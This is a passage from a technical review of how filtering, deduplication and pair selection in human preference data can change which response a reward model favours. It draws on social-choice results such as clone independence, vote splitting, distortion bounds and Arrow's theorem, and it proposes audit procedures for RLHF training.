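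Suppose a model produces four responses equally often. With N = 2 and a freshly drawn rejected response, the best response is chosen in 44% of draws, and its learned reward is 0.34 higher than the second best's. With N = 8, those figures rise to 90% and 2.24. The formula uses only each response's rank and frequency, so the best response gets the same lead whether its true reward is much higher than the second best's or only slightly higher.

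Filtering the base distribution changes the gaps between responses but not their order. If the developer removes the second-best response, the best one's lead over the third falls from 0.85 to 0.51 with N = 2. The gap between two responses grows faster with N when a larger share of responses lies between them. The researchers call this share the "between mass".

In practice, the rejected response usually comes from the same N candidates, chosen either at random (best-versus-random) or because it is the worst (best-versus-worst). The better response then wins every time a given pair appears, so the fitted reward gaps grow without limit unless the rewards are bounded. If the developer keeps the rewards within a fixed range, the gaps approach those of the independent versions as N grows. The bound on the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/(N − 1) for best-versus-random and exponentially for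 best-versus-worst.

A larger N widens the margins but reduces connectivity. If the rejected response is freshly drawn, nearly every comparison involves the best response once N is large enough. If it is instead the worst of a separate set, nearly every comparison is between the best and worst responses, and the data contain almost no information about the responses in between.

The experiments mostly support this. On synthetic data, a large N gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs, but from 8,192 pairs upwards N = 2 was as good or better, beating N = 8 by as much as 10 percentage points at 131,072 pairs. On UltraFeedback prompts, with an existing reward model as the judge, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, though the second setup required half as many generated responses. On these prompts, a small N eventually matched a large N but never exceeded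 it. Best-versus-worst pairs gave higher accuracy than best-versus-random pairs when there were few pairs, and the same accuracy when there were many.

Pukdee and colleagues also varied how often responses of different quality entered the candidate sets. For safety data, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while removing low-scoring responses or adding high-scoring ones reduced it. For mathematics problems, adding high-scoring responses also hurt, and removing medium-scoring ones helped. For general prompts, removing responses from the crowded middle-to-high range helped. A single quality threshold would therefore affect the three kinds of data differently.

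They advise using a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating responses is the bottleneck. They also advise choosing a base distribution that puts responses between the ones the reward model most needs to separate. The advice about scarce labels needs a correction. They state that a knockout tournament finds the best of N with about log₂ N comparisons, but log₂ N is the number of rounds. The tournament takes N − 1 comparisons, which is fifteen rather than four when N is 16. If people make those comparisons, the developer pays for fifteen labels but trains on only one.

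The assumption of a single true reward matters even more when responses are removed. Suppose five annotators each pick a best and a worst colour from R, B and G, and only the comparison between those two is kept. Two annotators pick R as best and B as worst, and three pick B as best and G as worst. Every retained comparison agrees with the order R, B, G, so R wins. The retained data omit the three annotators' preference for B over R.

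With best-versus-random, R and B are still compared, on average 2.5 times, with B winning 1.5 and R winning 1. Neither ever loses to G, so B wins overall. The same five rankings produce different winners depending on how the developer picks the rejected response.

### A procedure for filtering

Before annotation, a developer should delete only exact duplicates and responses that annotators must not see or cannot sensibly judge. Other filtering can wait until after annotation, when the developer can mark data as excluded instead of erasing it. If annotating every weak response costs too much, the developer can annotate them for a random sample of prompts and still compare results with and without the filter.

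| Target of the filter | When to apply it | What to log | When to refit on unfiltered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, private or broken responses | Before annotation | Source, reason and, where lawful, the text | No labels exist, so score the deleted texts with the finished model |
| Weak but readable responses | After annotation | Every vote on them | When their combined share exceeds the winner's lead |
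| Near-ties and split votes | Preferably never, since vote shares can replace the threshold | Each annotator's choice and its strength | Whenever a prompt has three or more responses and loses a pair |
| Labels that a model disputes | After people have checked a sample | The original label and the model's score | Always |
| Middle responses in best-of-N | When building the pairs | Every comparison made, or the full ranking | Whenever several people chose the best and worst |

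The developer can first fit a separate reward for each response, once with the filter and once without. This takes little computing and shows which prompts get a different winning response. Before trusting the filtered fit, the developer should check that the retained pairs still connect all the responses to each prompt. If they don't, the missing comparison is worth collecting, because no penalty can replace the judgment that the filter removed.

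If the winner changes on more than a handful of prompts, the next step is the full audit described earlier. If the developer has to reduce the data anyway, the effect of deleting a whole response is easier to work out than the effect of deleting scattered pairs, because the removal formula still predicts the result.

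## Handling near-duplicate responses

Developers often deduplicate sampled responses by keeping one from each group that gives the same answer in nearly the same words. This usually removes many responses. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model concentrates its probability on a few kinds of answer, so repeated sampling returns the same answer with different wording, a reordered explanation or more padding.

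Deduplication is more likely to change the winner than a filter that deletes the same number of unrelated responses. The terms of unrelated responses partly cancel in the removal formula, because some favour the winner and others favour its rival. Near-copies get almost the same results against every other response, so their terms tend to have the same sign and add up. Suppose six of ten equally frequent responses paraphrase one answer, and each contributes 0.02 to the winner's lead. Removing five of the six reduces that lead by 0.10. It also removes half the comparison distribution, so the safety rule could rule out a change of winner only if the lead exceeded 0.5.

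### Clones in the colour example

In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a definition of copies that depends only on how people rank the candidates. As Procaccia and colleagues restate it, a group of candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them. R and G are clones because they are adjacent in every ranking, and no other pair of colours qualifies. Removing G is therefore deduplication in Tideman's sense, even though red and green look nothing alike.

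Tideman's independence of clones condition has two parts. Removing a clone must not change whether any particular outsider wins, and if a clone wins, some member of its group must still win after another member is removed. A clone may change which member of its own group comes first. The colour example violates both parts, because R wins when G is present and the outsider B wins when G is removed. Removing R instead would also make B the winner, because B beats each of them by three votes to two.

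Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, write that the Borda count "badly violates" this condition, and that near-copies may be quite common among chatbot responses. They also describe a looser definition, under which two responses are clones if majorities treat them alike against every other response. This definition is too loose for filtering. In the earlier example with seven annotators, X and Z would count as clones because both lose to Y, although two of the seven rankings separate them. X and Y would also count, because both beat Z. An auditor who has only majority labels therefore can't use them to find duplicates.

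### When a copy helps its original

Suppose C is a copy of X, and a rival Y has the same win rate against both. The copy's term in the gap between X and Y is then

D(C) × [P(X over C) − P(Y over X)].

With pairwise comparisons, a copy helps the original response if annotators prefer the original to the copy more often than they prefer the rival to the original. In the colour example, 100% of annotators prefer R to G and 60% prefer B to R, so G helps R. In the table, the share of annotators who prefer R to G varies, while B's win rate against both stays at 60%.

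| Share preferring R to G | R's lead over B | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.067 | R |
| 80% | 0 | R and B tie |
| 50% | −0.10 | B |
| 0% | −0.267 | G |

Adding a slightly worse copy of a response can therefore make the original win, provided nearly all annotators notice the difference. The difference can be as small as a typo, because votes don't record strength of preference. If annotators can't tell the copy from the original, B wins, as it does after deduplication. Developers can reduce the effect by letting annotators declare a tie and counting it as half a win for each response.

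Ties don't solve the whole problem, because even an identical copy of one response can change which of the others wins. Procaccia and colleagues construct a population in which a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time and c beats a 55% of the time. Each response's Borda score is the sum of its win rates, including 0.5 against itself, which gives 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. If c appears twice, the scores become 2.04 for a, 2.14 for b and 1.91 for each c. The winner changes from a to b because b usually beats the added copy and a usually loses to it.

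### When copies split the vote

Copies have the opposite effect if annotators see a list of responses and pick only the best. Suppose 60% of annotators want an informative answer and 40% want a concise one. With one answer of each kind, the informative one wins. With two equally good informative answers, each gets 30% and the concise answer wins with 40%. Conitzer and colleagues describe the same effect in a vote on where to eat. An Indian restaurant wins when the two floors of a Chinese restaurant are listed separately, although 52% of the group prefer Chinese food.

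Xu and colleagues show how the 60–40 split affects the rewards. The standard model for choices from a list makes each response's chance of being picked proportional to the exponential of its reward. The concise answer's fitted reward therefore exceeds that of either informative answer by ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29. If the developer removes one informative answer before annotation, the remaining one's reward exceeds the concise answer's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

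Removing the copy after annotation has a different effect, because the 30% of choices that went to it now point to a response that no longer exists. If the developer discards those choices, the remaining informative answer has 30 votes and the concise one still has 40. To correct the count, the developer has to transfer the deleted copy's votes to the remaining copy or ask the annotators again.

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting such choices into pairs might be more robust, but warn that it may have other flaws. The conversion fails here if the label records only the best response. Each choice becomes a win for the chosen response over every other response on the list, so the concise answer beats each informative one by 40 to 30, and its lead is still 0.29. Full rankings solve the problem because everyone who wants an informative answer ranks both informative answers above the concise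 one, so each beats it by 60 to 40.

A starting model that writes what most people like can make vote splitting worse. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, 60% of people preferred one kind of message, and the starting model wrote that kind 80% of the time. Training on pairs produced a policy that consistently wrote the popular kind, while training on longer lists led to the unpopular kind just as consistently.

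They prove that, with unlimited data, this failure occurs when the popular kind's share of the vote is below its average share of the responses in lists that contain both kinds. The proof assumes that people are indifferent between responses of the same kind and that the reward model scores those responses equally. In lists of two, each kind always makes up half the list, so the failure can't occur if the popular kind has a majority of the vote. With the starting model in the simulation, the popular kind's average share of the list is 60% in lists of three and about 66% in lists of four. A 60% majority is exactly on the boundary with three responses and loses with four.

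They also tested the effect on a trained reward model, using the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer, and GPT-4 a more informative one. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and to learn more about the question 70% of the time. The researchers built one training set of 800 pairs, with one answer from each model, and another of 800 lists, with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers per list. In both sets, the simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time.

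The reward model trained on pairs almost always scored GPT-4's answers higher, and it predicted about 70% of test choices correctly. The one trained on lists tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher, and its accuracy fell below 50%. A reward model that had learned the true 70–30 preference would predict that the single GPT-3.5 answer wins only 12.5% of choices from a list of four, because it treats the three GPT-4 answers as separate alternatives. The GPT-3.5 answer won about 30%, so training raised its reward. The paper's illustration of this point, in which people choose the concise answer 40% of the time in pairs, contains an error. It reports that the model's predicted share for the concise answer rises to two thirds when there are three informative answers, but that share should fall to 2/11, or about 18%.

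If annotators are indifferent among the three GPT-4 answers, each gets about 23% of the choices. Removing one before annotation would raise the other two to 35% each, above the concise answer's 30%. The experiment used simulated annotators and one prompt, with results averaged over three training runs, but the researchers say other prompts gave similar results. Longer lists occur in practice, for example when a language model suggests several messages to a customer-service agent, who sends one.

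Their remark that the flaw is "not pronounced" with pairwise data therefore holds for vote splitting but not for the Borda effect. Removing G changes the winner even though all the colour comparisons are pairwise.

Some training methods are sensitive to near-duplicates even when they learn from pairs of responses. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the diversity of people's preferences, uses the logarithm of a response's probability as its reward. If preferences between two messages split 60–40, it makes each wording of the popular message 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the unpopular one. With 10 ways to write the popular message and 100 ways to write the unpopular one, the policy writes the popular message only 13% of the time. Deduplicating the training data wouldn't help, because the copies are texts that the policy could write, whether or not they appear in the data. Xu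 and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, which have more possible paraphrases.

### Weighting responses by how much space they represent

Procaccia and colleagues extend Tideman's idea to responses that are similar but not identical. They represent each response by numerical features, such as its embedding, and measure how far apart two responses are. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every candidate set and every tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has two results:

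- the new response and the existing one get rewards within δ of each other;
- no existing response's reward changes by more than δ.

The definition assumes that the recorded win rates match those of the annotator population. It is stricter than Tideman's condition because it applies to every reward, not only to the winner. It also covers removal, since deleting the added response restores the original set. Standard Bradley-Terry training does not satisfy the definition, as the example with a, b and c proves.

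Their alternative weights each response by the share of the response space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. They multiply the loss for each pair by both responses' weights, and weight the regularisation penalty in the same way. The fitted rewards then rank responses by weighted average win rate. The weights replace D in the Borda score. However, the removal formula no longer predicts the effect of a deletion, because a deleted response's region goes to its nearest neighbours instead of being shared proportionally among all the others.

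They illustrate this with a unit square. Three responses are at its corners, and a fourth is a near-copy of the one at (1, 1).

| Response | Weight without the copy | Weight with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the copy | none | 0.395 |

The original and its copy together have a weight of 0.420, only slightly more than the original had alone. With equal weights, their share would have grown from one third to one half.

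Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust if each annotator's reward changes gradually as responses move apart. They also assume that each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model, so annotators must choose between near-copies almost at random. The colour example would violate these assumptions if R and G had nearly identical embeddings, because all five annotators prefer R.

Weighting might then leave the winner unchanged. Under any set of weights, R's lead over B is

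0.5 × (G's weight) − 0.1,

so R wins if G's weight is above 0.2 and B wins if it is below. If B represents half of the response space and R and G a quarter each, R still wins. An uneven split like the one in the square would let geometry decide the election. B would win if G had the original's weight of 0.025, and R would win if G had the copy's weight of 0.395.

The researchers also tested the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses and played three types of annotator:

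| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

The original data set had 1,000 comparisons between responses about food, art or romance. A second set of 1,000 added a fourth topic, restaurants, that nearly duplicated food. Under standard training, the topic with the highest average reward changed from romance to art. Under weighted training, the average rewards for the three original topics stayed roughly the same.

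The change under standard training follows from the tastes in the table. If the simulated annotators followed them exactly, romance would beat art and art would beat food, each by 70 to 30, and food would beat romance by 60 to 40. Those results put romance first when the three topics are equally common and art first when food counts twice. The study adds evidence that the effect persists when neural networks score newly written texts, each used in only one comparison. But it used one prompt, simulated annotators and tastes that form a majority cycle. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't show how often copies cause problems in practice, and that answers to an ordinary request to describe Paris may not divide so sharply by topic.

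### Deleting, clustering or reweighting

| Procedure | Winner in the colour example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all but one copy | B | Deleting a response that differs in substance |
| Cluster copies and give them one reward | B | Losing preferences between members of a cluster |
| Reweight by region | R or B, depending on G's weight | Letting the embedding decide |

Deleting near-duplicates is the simplest procedure, but it requires a threshold for how similar two responses must be. Responses with similar wording can have opposite meanings. "Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize" and "Oppenheimer never won a Nobel Prize" differ by one word, and an embedding might place them close together. The order of deletion can also change which responses remain. If A is close to B and B is close to C, but A is not close to C, starting from B keeps only B, while starting from A keeps A and C. If the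 group of near-duplicates wins, keeping a worse copy puts the worse text first.

No threshold for merging near-duplicate responses makes standard training robust to them. Procaccia and colleagues note that merging exact copies before training satisfies the condition for exact clones, but similar preprocessing cannot satisfy their condition for approximate clones.

They suggest clustering for data in which each response appears in only one comparison, because a cluster collects enough comparisons to estimate its win rate. The developer also has to give every pair of clusters the same total weight. Suppose the developer only relabels the copy of c as c. There are then twice as many comparisons of a with c, and of b with c, as of a with b. Without a regularisation penalty, fitting those comparisons gives the same rewards as before the relabelling, so b still wins. Weighting the pairs equally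 makes a the winner again. Clusters can also be near-copies of one another, as food and restaurants were.

Giving each cluster a single reward also discards real preferences. If R and G were clustered together, they would get equal rewards, even though all five annotators prefer R to G. Fitting a second set of rewards within each cluster keeps that information. In a model with shared weights, the second fit should be checked separately, because a linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference between near-copies, as described earlier.

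Reweighting keeps every response and every label, and it avoids a sharp threshold. But Halpern and colleagues point out that its guarantee depends on the chosen embedding, distance measure and response space, so the developer still has to decide when two responses count as close. In the Paris study, the response space was a high-dimensional cube, though other choices gave similar results. Much of such a space may not correspond to text anyone would write, so a garbled response far from the others could represent a large region and get more weight than a sensible answer with several neighbours. Reweighting also doesn't address vote splitting unless the developer changes how the loss handles choices from lists.

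An auditor can fit a separate reward for each response under all three procedures and compare the winners, trying several thresholds for deletion and clustering. If the winner is always the same, the treatment of duplicates doesn't matter for that prompt. If it changes, the auditor should show annotators pairs from the suspected group and let them declare ties. Frequent ties support treating the responses as one answer. If annotators consistently prefer one member, the developer should keep that one.

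## Following a changed winner into the trained model

A filter affects users only if it changes what the language model writes. Halpern and colleagues stress that the policy is what ultimately matters, and that it can lack good aggregation properties even when the reward model has them. How much a reversal of R and B changes the policy depends on the gap between their rewards, how strongly the developer optimises, and how often the starting model already wrote each colour.

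### From rewards to probabilities

For a single prompt, the policy that maximises the standard objective, average reward − (1/β) × KL, is

new probability of X = base probability of X × exp(β × r(X)) / total,

where the base is the starting policy and the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another cannot help. The value of an extra sliver on X is r(X) − (1/β) × log(new probability / base probability), apart from a constant, so this quantity must be the same for every response. Solving for the new probability gives the formula.

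Dividing the formula for X by the formula for Y removes the total:

new odds of X against Y = base odds × exp(β × (r(X) − r(Y))).

The table shows the formula's results for the colours at three strengths of optimisation, starting from a base model that is equally likely to give any available colour.

| Treatment of G | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the data and available to the policy | R 51%, B 38%, G 11% | R 71%, B 28%, G 1% | R 95%, B 5%, G about 0% |
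| In the data, but blocked when the policy answers | R 58%, B 42% | R 71%, B 29% | R 95%, B 5% |
| Out of the data and blocked | R 40%, B 60% | R 23%, B 77% | R 2%, B 98% |

The order reverses only when the rewards are refitted without G, which turns R's lead of 0.31 over B into a deficit of 0.41. That change of 0.71 halves R's odds against B when β is 1 and divides them by about 1,200 when β is 10. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that strong optimisation can magnify aggregation errors that look minor in the rewards.

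The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, which in turn depends on the penalty λ when the developer uses majority labels. With the earlier fits to those labels, the policy at β = 1 outputs "blue" 83% of the time if λ = 0.1 and 97% if λ = 0.01. An auditor who compares two filters should therefore keep both β and λ fixed.

The base policy can also hide a reversal. Suppose it says "red" 70% of the time and "blue" 30%, and the developer has removed G. At β = 1 the new policy still says "red" 61% of the time, although B has the higher reward. B becomes the more common answer only when β exceeds

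ln(0.7/0.3) / 0.41,

or about 2.1. The winner is the response whose probability grows by the largest factor, and this need not be the response that the policy writes most often.

### Responses that the policy can still write

The policy can still write "green" after the developer deletes G from the data. G's reward then depends on how the reward model generalises.

Suppose first that each colour has its own reward and training includes a very small penalty on large rewards. Without G in the data, B gets a reward of about 0.20 and R about −0.20, while G stays at zero because nothing pushes it away. Starting from a uniform base with β = 10, the trained policy outputs "blue" 87% of the time, "green" 11.5% and "red" 1.5%. "Green" is therefore more than seven times as common as "red", although all five annotators prefer red to green.

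A neural network has no such neutral default. It scores "green" by its resemblance to other texts, including responses to other prompts. If that produced a reward of 0.40, the policy would output "green" 88% of the time, even though nobody ranks it first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* notes in its review of earlier work that misgeneralisation of this kind and shifts between training data and later use are both known weaknesses of reward models.

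A developer who wants the policy to avoid G can keep the comparisons that G loses in the training data, or block G from the policy's answers if a test can reliably recognise it. Keeping G in the data preserves its effect on R and B, so the developer may have to choose between a reward model that has learned to score G low and one that G hasn't influenced. A different aggregation rule can avoid that choice.

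### Training a language model on the colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained language models on their colour example. They started with three copies of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, in the version without instruction tuning. One copy became the reward model, and the second became a policy trained against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

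The third copy learned through self-play preference optimisation, which uses no reward model. This method samples several answers from the current policy, scores each by the average share of voters who prefer it to each of the others, and makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In theory it approaches a maximal lottery, a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin.

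The voters were synthetic. For each of 2,048 comparisons, a program drew two different colours at random, then a voter, and recorded which one the voter ranked higher. The prompt contained a request for a favourite colour from a list and the beginning of the answer, so the policy only had to add the colour word.

| Voters' preferences | PPO with a reward model | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| The five annotators, with R, G and B | R, with probability near 1 | B, with probability near 1 |
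| The same five, with only R and B | B, with probability near 1 | B, with probability near 1 |
| A majority cycle among the three colours | One arbitrary colour, green in the reported run | About a third for each colour |

Sampling luck is unlikely to explain the first two rows. With three colours, each pair has about 683 comparisons, and R's expected lead over B in average win rate is nearly five standard errors. With two colours, all 2,048 comparisons are between R and B, and B's 60% majority is about nine standard errors above an even split.

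In the cycle, the three colours have equal Borda scores, so chance in sampling and training decides which one gets the highest reward. PPO then settled completely on that colour because the researchers set the KL penalty to zero. A zero penalty is equivalent to an infinitely large β, under which the colour with the highest reward eventually gets all the probability, however small its lead. With β = 10 and a uniform base, a reward lead of 0.05 over both other colours would give the leading colour only 45% of the probability.

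Maura-Rivero and colleagues anticipate the objection that developers normally keep a KL penalty. They reply that the penalty only pulls the policy back towards a pretrained model whose preferences nobody has aligned. That is a fair criticism of the penalty as a remedy, but the near-certain answers in the table still come from an extreme setting. Under the policy formula, a model trained with moderate β would favour R or B but still produce both colours.

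Dropping G also changed the prompt, which now listed only two colours and left out green. This run therefore matches the last row of the earlier probability table, with G out of the data and effectively out of the answers. It doesn't test a policy that can still write the responses the filter removed. As an extra safeguard, the self-play method had a rule that any colour missing from the data loses to any colour present.

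The two methods also differed in their information and training schedules. Self-play used the exact vote shares in the data set, which is possible with three colours. For ordinary text it would need a learned model of preferences, which could itself be wrong about new responses. PPO ran for 4 epochs and self-play for 30, with a tenth of each self-play batch reserved for a uniform sample of the three colour words.

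The experiment shows that a Borda reversal can persist through neural reward-model training and reinforcement learning. It doesn't estimate how often a removal would change real answers, and it can't show which policy people would find more useful. The responses were one-word answers, which have no paraphrases and don't vary in length, accuracy or tone. The voters were synthetic, so they never misread a response or contradicted themselves, and the researchers gave them rankings already known to cause a reversal.

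### How much average benefit a policy can lose

Votes between B and R record who prefers which colour, but not how much they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much this can cost. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and define distortion as

best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy,

taken in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, the policy delivers only half the average benefit it could have delivered.

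They assume that a person prefers X to Y with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−s × (u(X) − u(Y)))),

where u is that person's utility and s measures how reliably people choose what they like better. (Gölz and colleagues call this number β, but it has nothing to do with the strength of optimisation.) When s is large, people almost always choose the better response, and their choices reveal little about how much better it is.

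Some loss is unavoidable when each person supplies one comparison. Suppose s = 4.6, which means that in 1% of comparisons between their worst possible response and their best, people choose the worst. Suppose also that about 19% of people get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from the rest, while everyone else gets 0 from that response and 0.1 from each of the rest. Every pairwise vote then splits evenly. The special response gives 2.3 times the average utility of any other, but no voting rule can identify it, because the data look the same whichever response is special.

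For large candidate sets, the general lower limit for any method is

F = (s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s)),

or 2.34 at s = 4.6. Nash learning, the family of methods to which self-play preference optimisation belongs, achieves this limit. For RLHF without a KL constraint, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is at most F², which is about 5.5 here. They also prove that in the worst case it grows at least roughly in proportion to s, about twice as fast as F.

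RLHF can do much worse once a KL constraint keeps the policy near the base model, and how much worse depends on which responses annotators compare. A numerical version of the construction uses three responses and sets s = 5.

| | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |

Z is by far the best response, but suppose the base policy almost never produces it and the KL constraint prevents a large increase in its probability. X and Y are then the only realistic outputs. X has more than six times Y's average utility, and people prefer it to Y 71% of the time. But Y beats Z in 3.6% of comparisons, while X beats Z in only 3.2%, because a few people care strongly about Y.

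If all three responses appear equally often, X gets a higher reward than Y. If Z appears more than about 109 times as often as either of them, nearly all the evidence about X and Y comes from comparisons with Z, and Y gets the higher reward. RLHF then shifts probability to Y, the worse of the two responses that the model can write.

Gölz and colleagues point out that many copies of Z would have the same effect as a skewed comparison distribution. Deleting the copies would put X back above Y and change what the policy writes, even though Z would have the highest reward either way. The auditor should therefore check how the reward model ranks the responses that the base policy is likely to produce, as well as which response wins.

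The size of this effect depends on how the model is optimised. With 150 copies of Z, Y's reward is only about 0.03 higher than X's, which at β = 10 raises Y's odds against X by about a third. The theorem instead covers RLHF that maximises reward within a fixed limit on KL divergence. It shows that distortion can grow exponentially with s in carefully constructed worst cases, but we can infer little from them about typical prompts.

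In the results so far, annotators compare two independent draws from one distribution. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited for any value of s if the developer instead chooses the two responses jointly. Pair filters, such as keeping only pairs with a wide margin, choose responses jointly, and so does taking best-of-N pairs from the same candidates. Removing a response and redrawing pairs from the rest keeps the draws independent. The guarantee for Nash learning holds however the developer chooses the pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing.

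Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the base policy, which is close to how many developers collect data. The exponential result doesn't cover that case. Heavy filtering moves the data away from that case, because the base policy still generates the kinds of responses that were deleted from the comparisons.

### When the policy supplies the next comparisons

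Developers often train in rounds, sampling new responses from the latest policy for annotators to compare. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) models this process, treating the next policy as a function of preferences, the distribution of sampled responses and the reference policy.

In the colours example, a second round can reverse the first round's result without any filter. After one round at β = 1, the policy outputs "red" 51% of the time, "blue" 38% and "green" 11%. If the developer draws the next pairs from this policy, G makes up 11% of the comparison distribution. R stays ahead of B only if G's share is above 20%, so B now wins, with a reward 0.19 higher than R's. Training again from the uniform base at β = 1 gives B 50%, R 41% and G 9%.

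In this example, optimisation made G rare, which had the same effect as removing it. An auditor comparing filtered and unfiltered training over several rounds should therefore save each round's candidate set. By the second round, the two versions differ both in what the filter removed and in what their policies generated.

### Separating aggregation from data quality and quantity

Most experiments that alter preference data and then evaluate the policy change several things at once. In Olmo 3, adding weak responses widened the contrast within pairs and altered the comparison distribution. The cleaning methods that Yeh and Li tested removed doubtful labels but also left fewer pairs. A better benchmark score could therefore come from cleaner labels, easier training examples or a different winner.

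*C2* (2026), a paper on reward models that use written criteria to judge responses, kept the number of pairs constant. For each of 20,000 prompts, the researchers generated eight responses and used a reward model to choose a pair through a tournament, then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures win rates adjusted for length, a Tulu 3 model trained on pairs chosen by C2 scored 6 points higher than one trained on pairs chosen by a standard reasoning reward model. For a Qwen3 model, the gain was 2.7 points.

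The researchers attribute the smaller gain to Qwen3's less varied responses, which give a better judge less to choose between. This is plausible, but the two base models differ in many other ways, and the experiment didn't vary diversity by itself. It also changed both the judge's accuracy and the choice of pairs, so we can't tell how much of the gains came from aggregation.

Human ratings allow a more direct measure of benefit. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and measured the result with ratings held back from training. For the worst-served group of people, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28. A new method that can give different groups different mixtures of coffees reduced it to 1.08. The policies were distributions over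 the four coffees, not language models, and the main comparison was between aggregation methods, with no coffee removed.

Brodkey and colleagues also analyse two ways of choosing pairs. One draws every pair equally often, and the other always includes a response from the current policy. For m responses, their bound on the number of comparisons needed grows with m(m − 1)/2 under the first and m − 1 under the second, so the factors for four coffees are 6 and 3. Both lead to the same guarantee. The choice of pairs affects how much data their method needs, whereas in RLHF it can also change which response training favours, however much data there is.

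None of these experiments removes responses from natural preference data and then checks whether the changed winner affects the trained language model. A developer could test this by training policies on the full data, on the data without the filtered responses, and on the random-deletion control from the earlier audit.

To separate the effect of aggregation from that of data quality, the developer can use the removal formula to divide the prompts into those where it predicts a new winner and those where it doesn't. A general change in data quality should affect both groups. If aggregation is responsible, the policy should shift mainly on the first group and towards the predicted winner. The two groups need similar winning margins before the filter, because a narrow winner is easier to change for any reason.

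### Testing a filter on the policy

An auditor can predict the effect before any reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the auditor takes the base model's log-probability of every candidate, including the removed responses, and adds β times the candidate's reward. Doing this separately for the filtered and unfiltered reward models gives two sets of totals, which the auditor converts back into probabilities. Prompts whose predicted probabilities barely differ between the two reward models are a low priority for reinforcement learning runs.

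Next, train one policy on each version of the data, with the same base model, prompts and settings, and repeat with several random seeds. Compare the top-scoring response to each prompt under the two reward models, then compare the probabilities that the two policies give to those responses. For any two responses X and Y, a fully optimised policy should satisfy

change in log-odds of X against Y = β × (r(X) − r(Y)),

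where the change is relative to the base. If the rewards reverse and the log-odds don't follow, training may have stopped early or the policy may be unable to treat the two responses separately.

The auditor should repeat this at a low, a normal and a high β. Under the formula, the difference between the two policies' log-odds grows in proportion to β, so if it is just as large at a very low β, it probably comes from the training run. A high β shows how bad a reversal could become, but it also encourages the policy to exploit errors in the reward model. New human comparisons of the two policies' answers can help distinguish an exploited error from a changed aggregate preference.

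The exact same long answer rarely appears twice, so the auditor can sample many answers from each policy, sort them by what they recommend or claim, and compare how often each kind appears. At β = 1, with only red and blue available, the filter lowers R's share from 58% to 40%. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% probability takes about 120 answers from each policy. The auditor should also count the kind of response that the filter removed separately, since that kind's share can rise even when the winner among the remaining responses stays the same.

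## Choosing an aggregation method that tolerates removals

A developer can make winners more stable by changing how the reward model combines votes instead of changing the filter. But when majorities form a cycle, no rule can name a single winner, follow the majority whenever only two responses remain, and keep the same winner whichever other responses are removed.

### The limit on single-winner rules

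An example from Mishra contains such a cycle.

| Share of annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | X | Y | Z |
| 45% | Y | Z | X |
| 25% | Z | X | Y |

Here 55% prefer X to Y, 75% prefer Y to Z and 70% prefer Z to X. As in the earlier cycle, removing the response that the winner beats leaves only the winner and the response that beats it. Declaring a three-way tie doesn't help, because contraction consistency would require the two responses left after a removal to stay joint winners, even though a majority prefers one of them.

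Mishra uses these rankings to show that two sensible voting rules can disagree, although he mistakenly swaps their results. Y wins if only first choices count, but X wins if the developer drops Z, which has the fewest first choices, and transfers its votes to X, the second choice of the annotators who ranked Z first.

Arrow's theorem covers any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into one collective ranking, so it doesn't assume majority voting. With three or more responses, such a rule can satisfy both Pareto optimality and Arrow's version of independence only if it is a dictatorship, in which one annotator's preferences always prevail.

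Arrow's theorem concerns changes in preferences, but it also limits how well a rule can tolerate removals. Suppose a developer reruns a single-winner rule on the remaining responses, using only the comparisons among them. The winner of any pair then depends only on how annotators order that pair, as Arrow's condition requires. If the rule also satisfies contraction consistency, the winner of any three responses must beat each of the other two head to head. The rule's pairwise choices therefore never form a cycle, so they make up a ranking, and Arrow's theorem applies. Any single-winner rule that gives annotators equal weight and respects unanimous preferences must therefore, for some set of rankings, change its winner when a losing response is removed.

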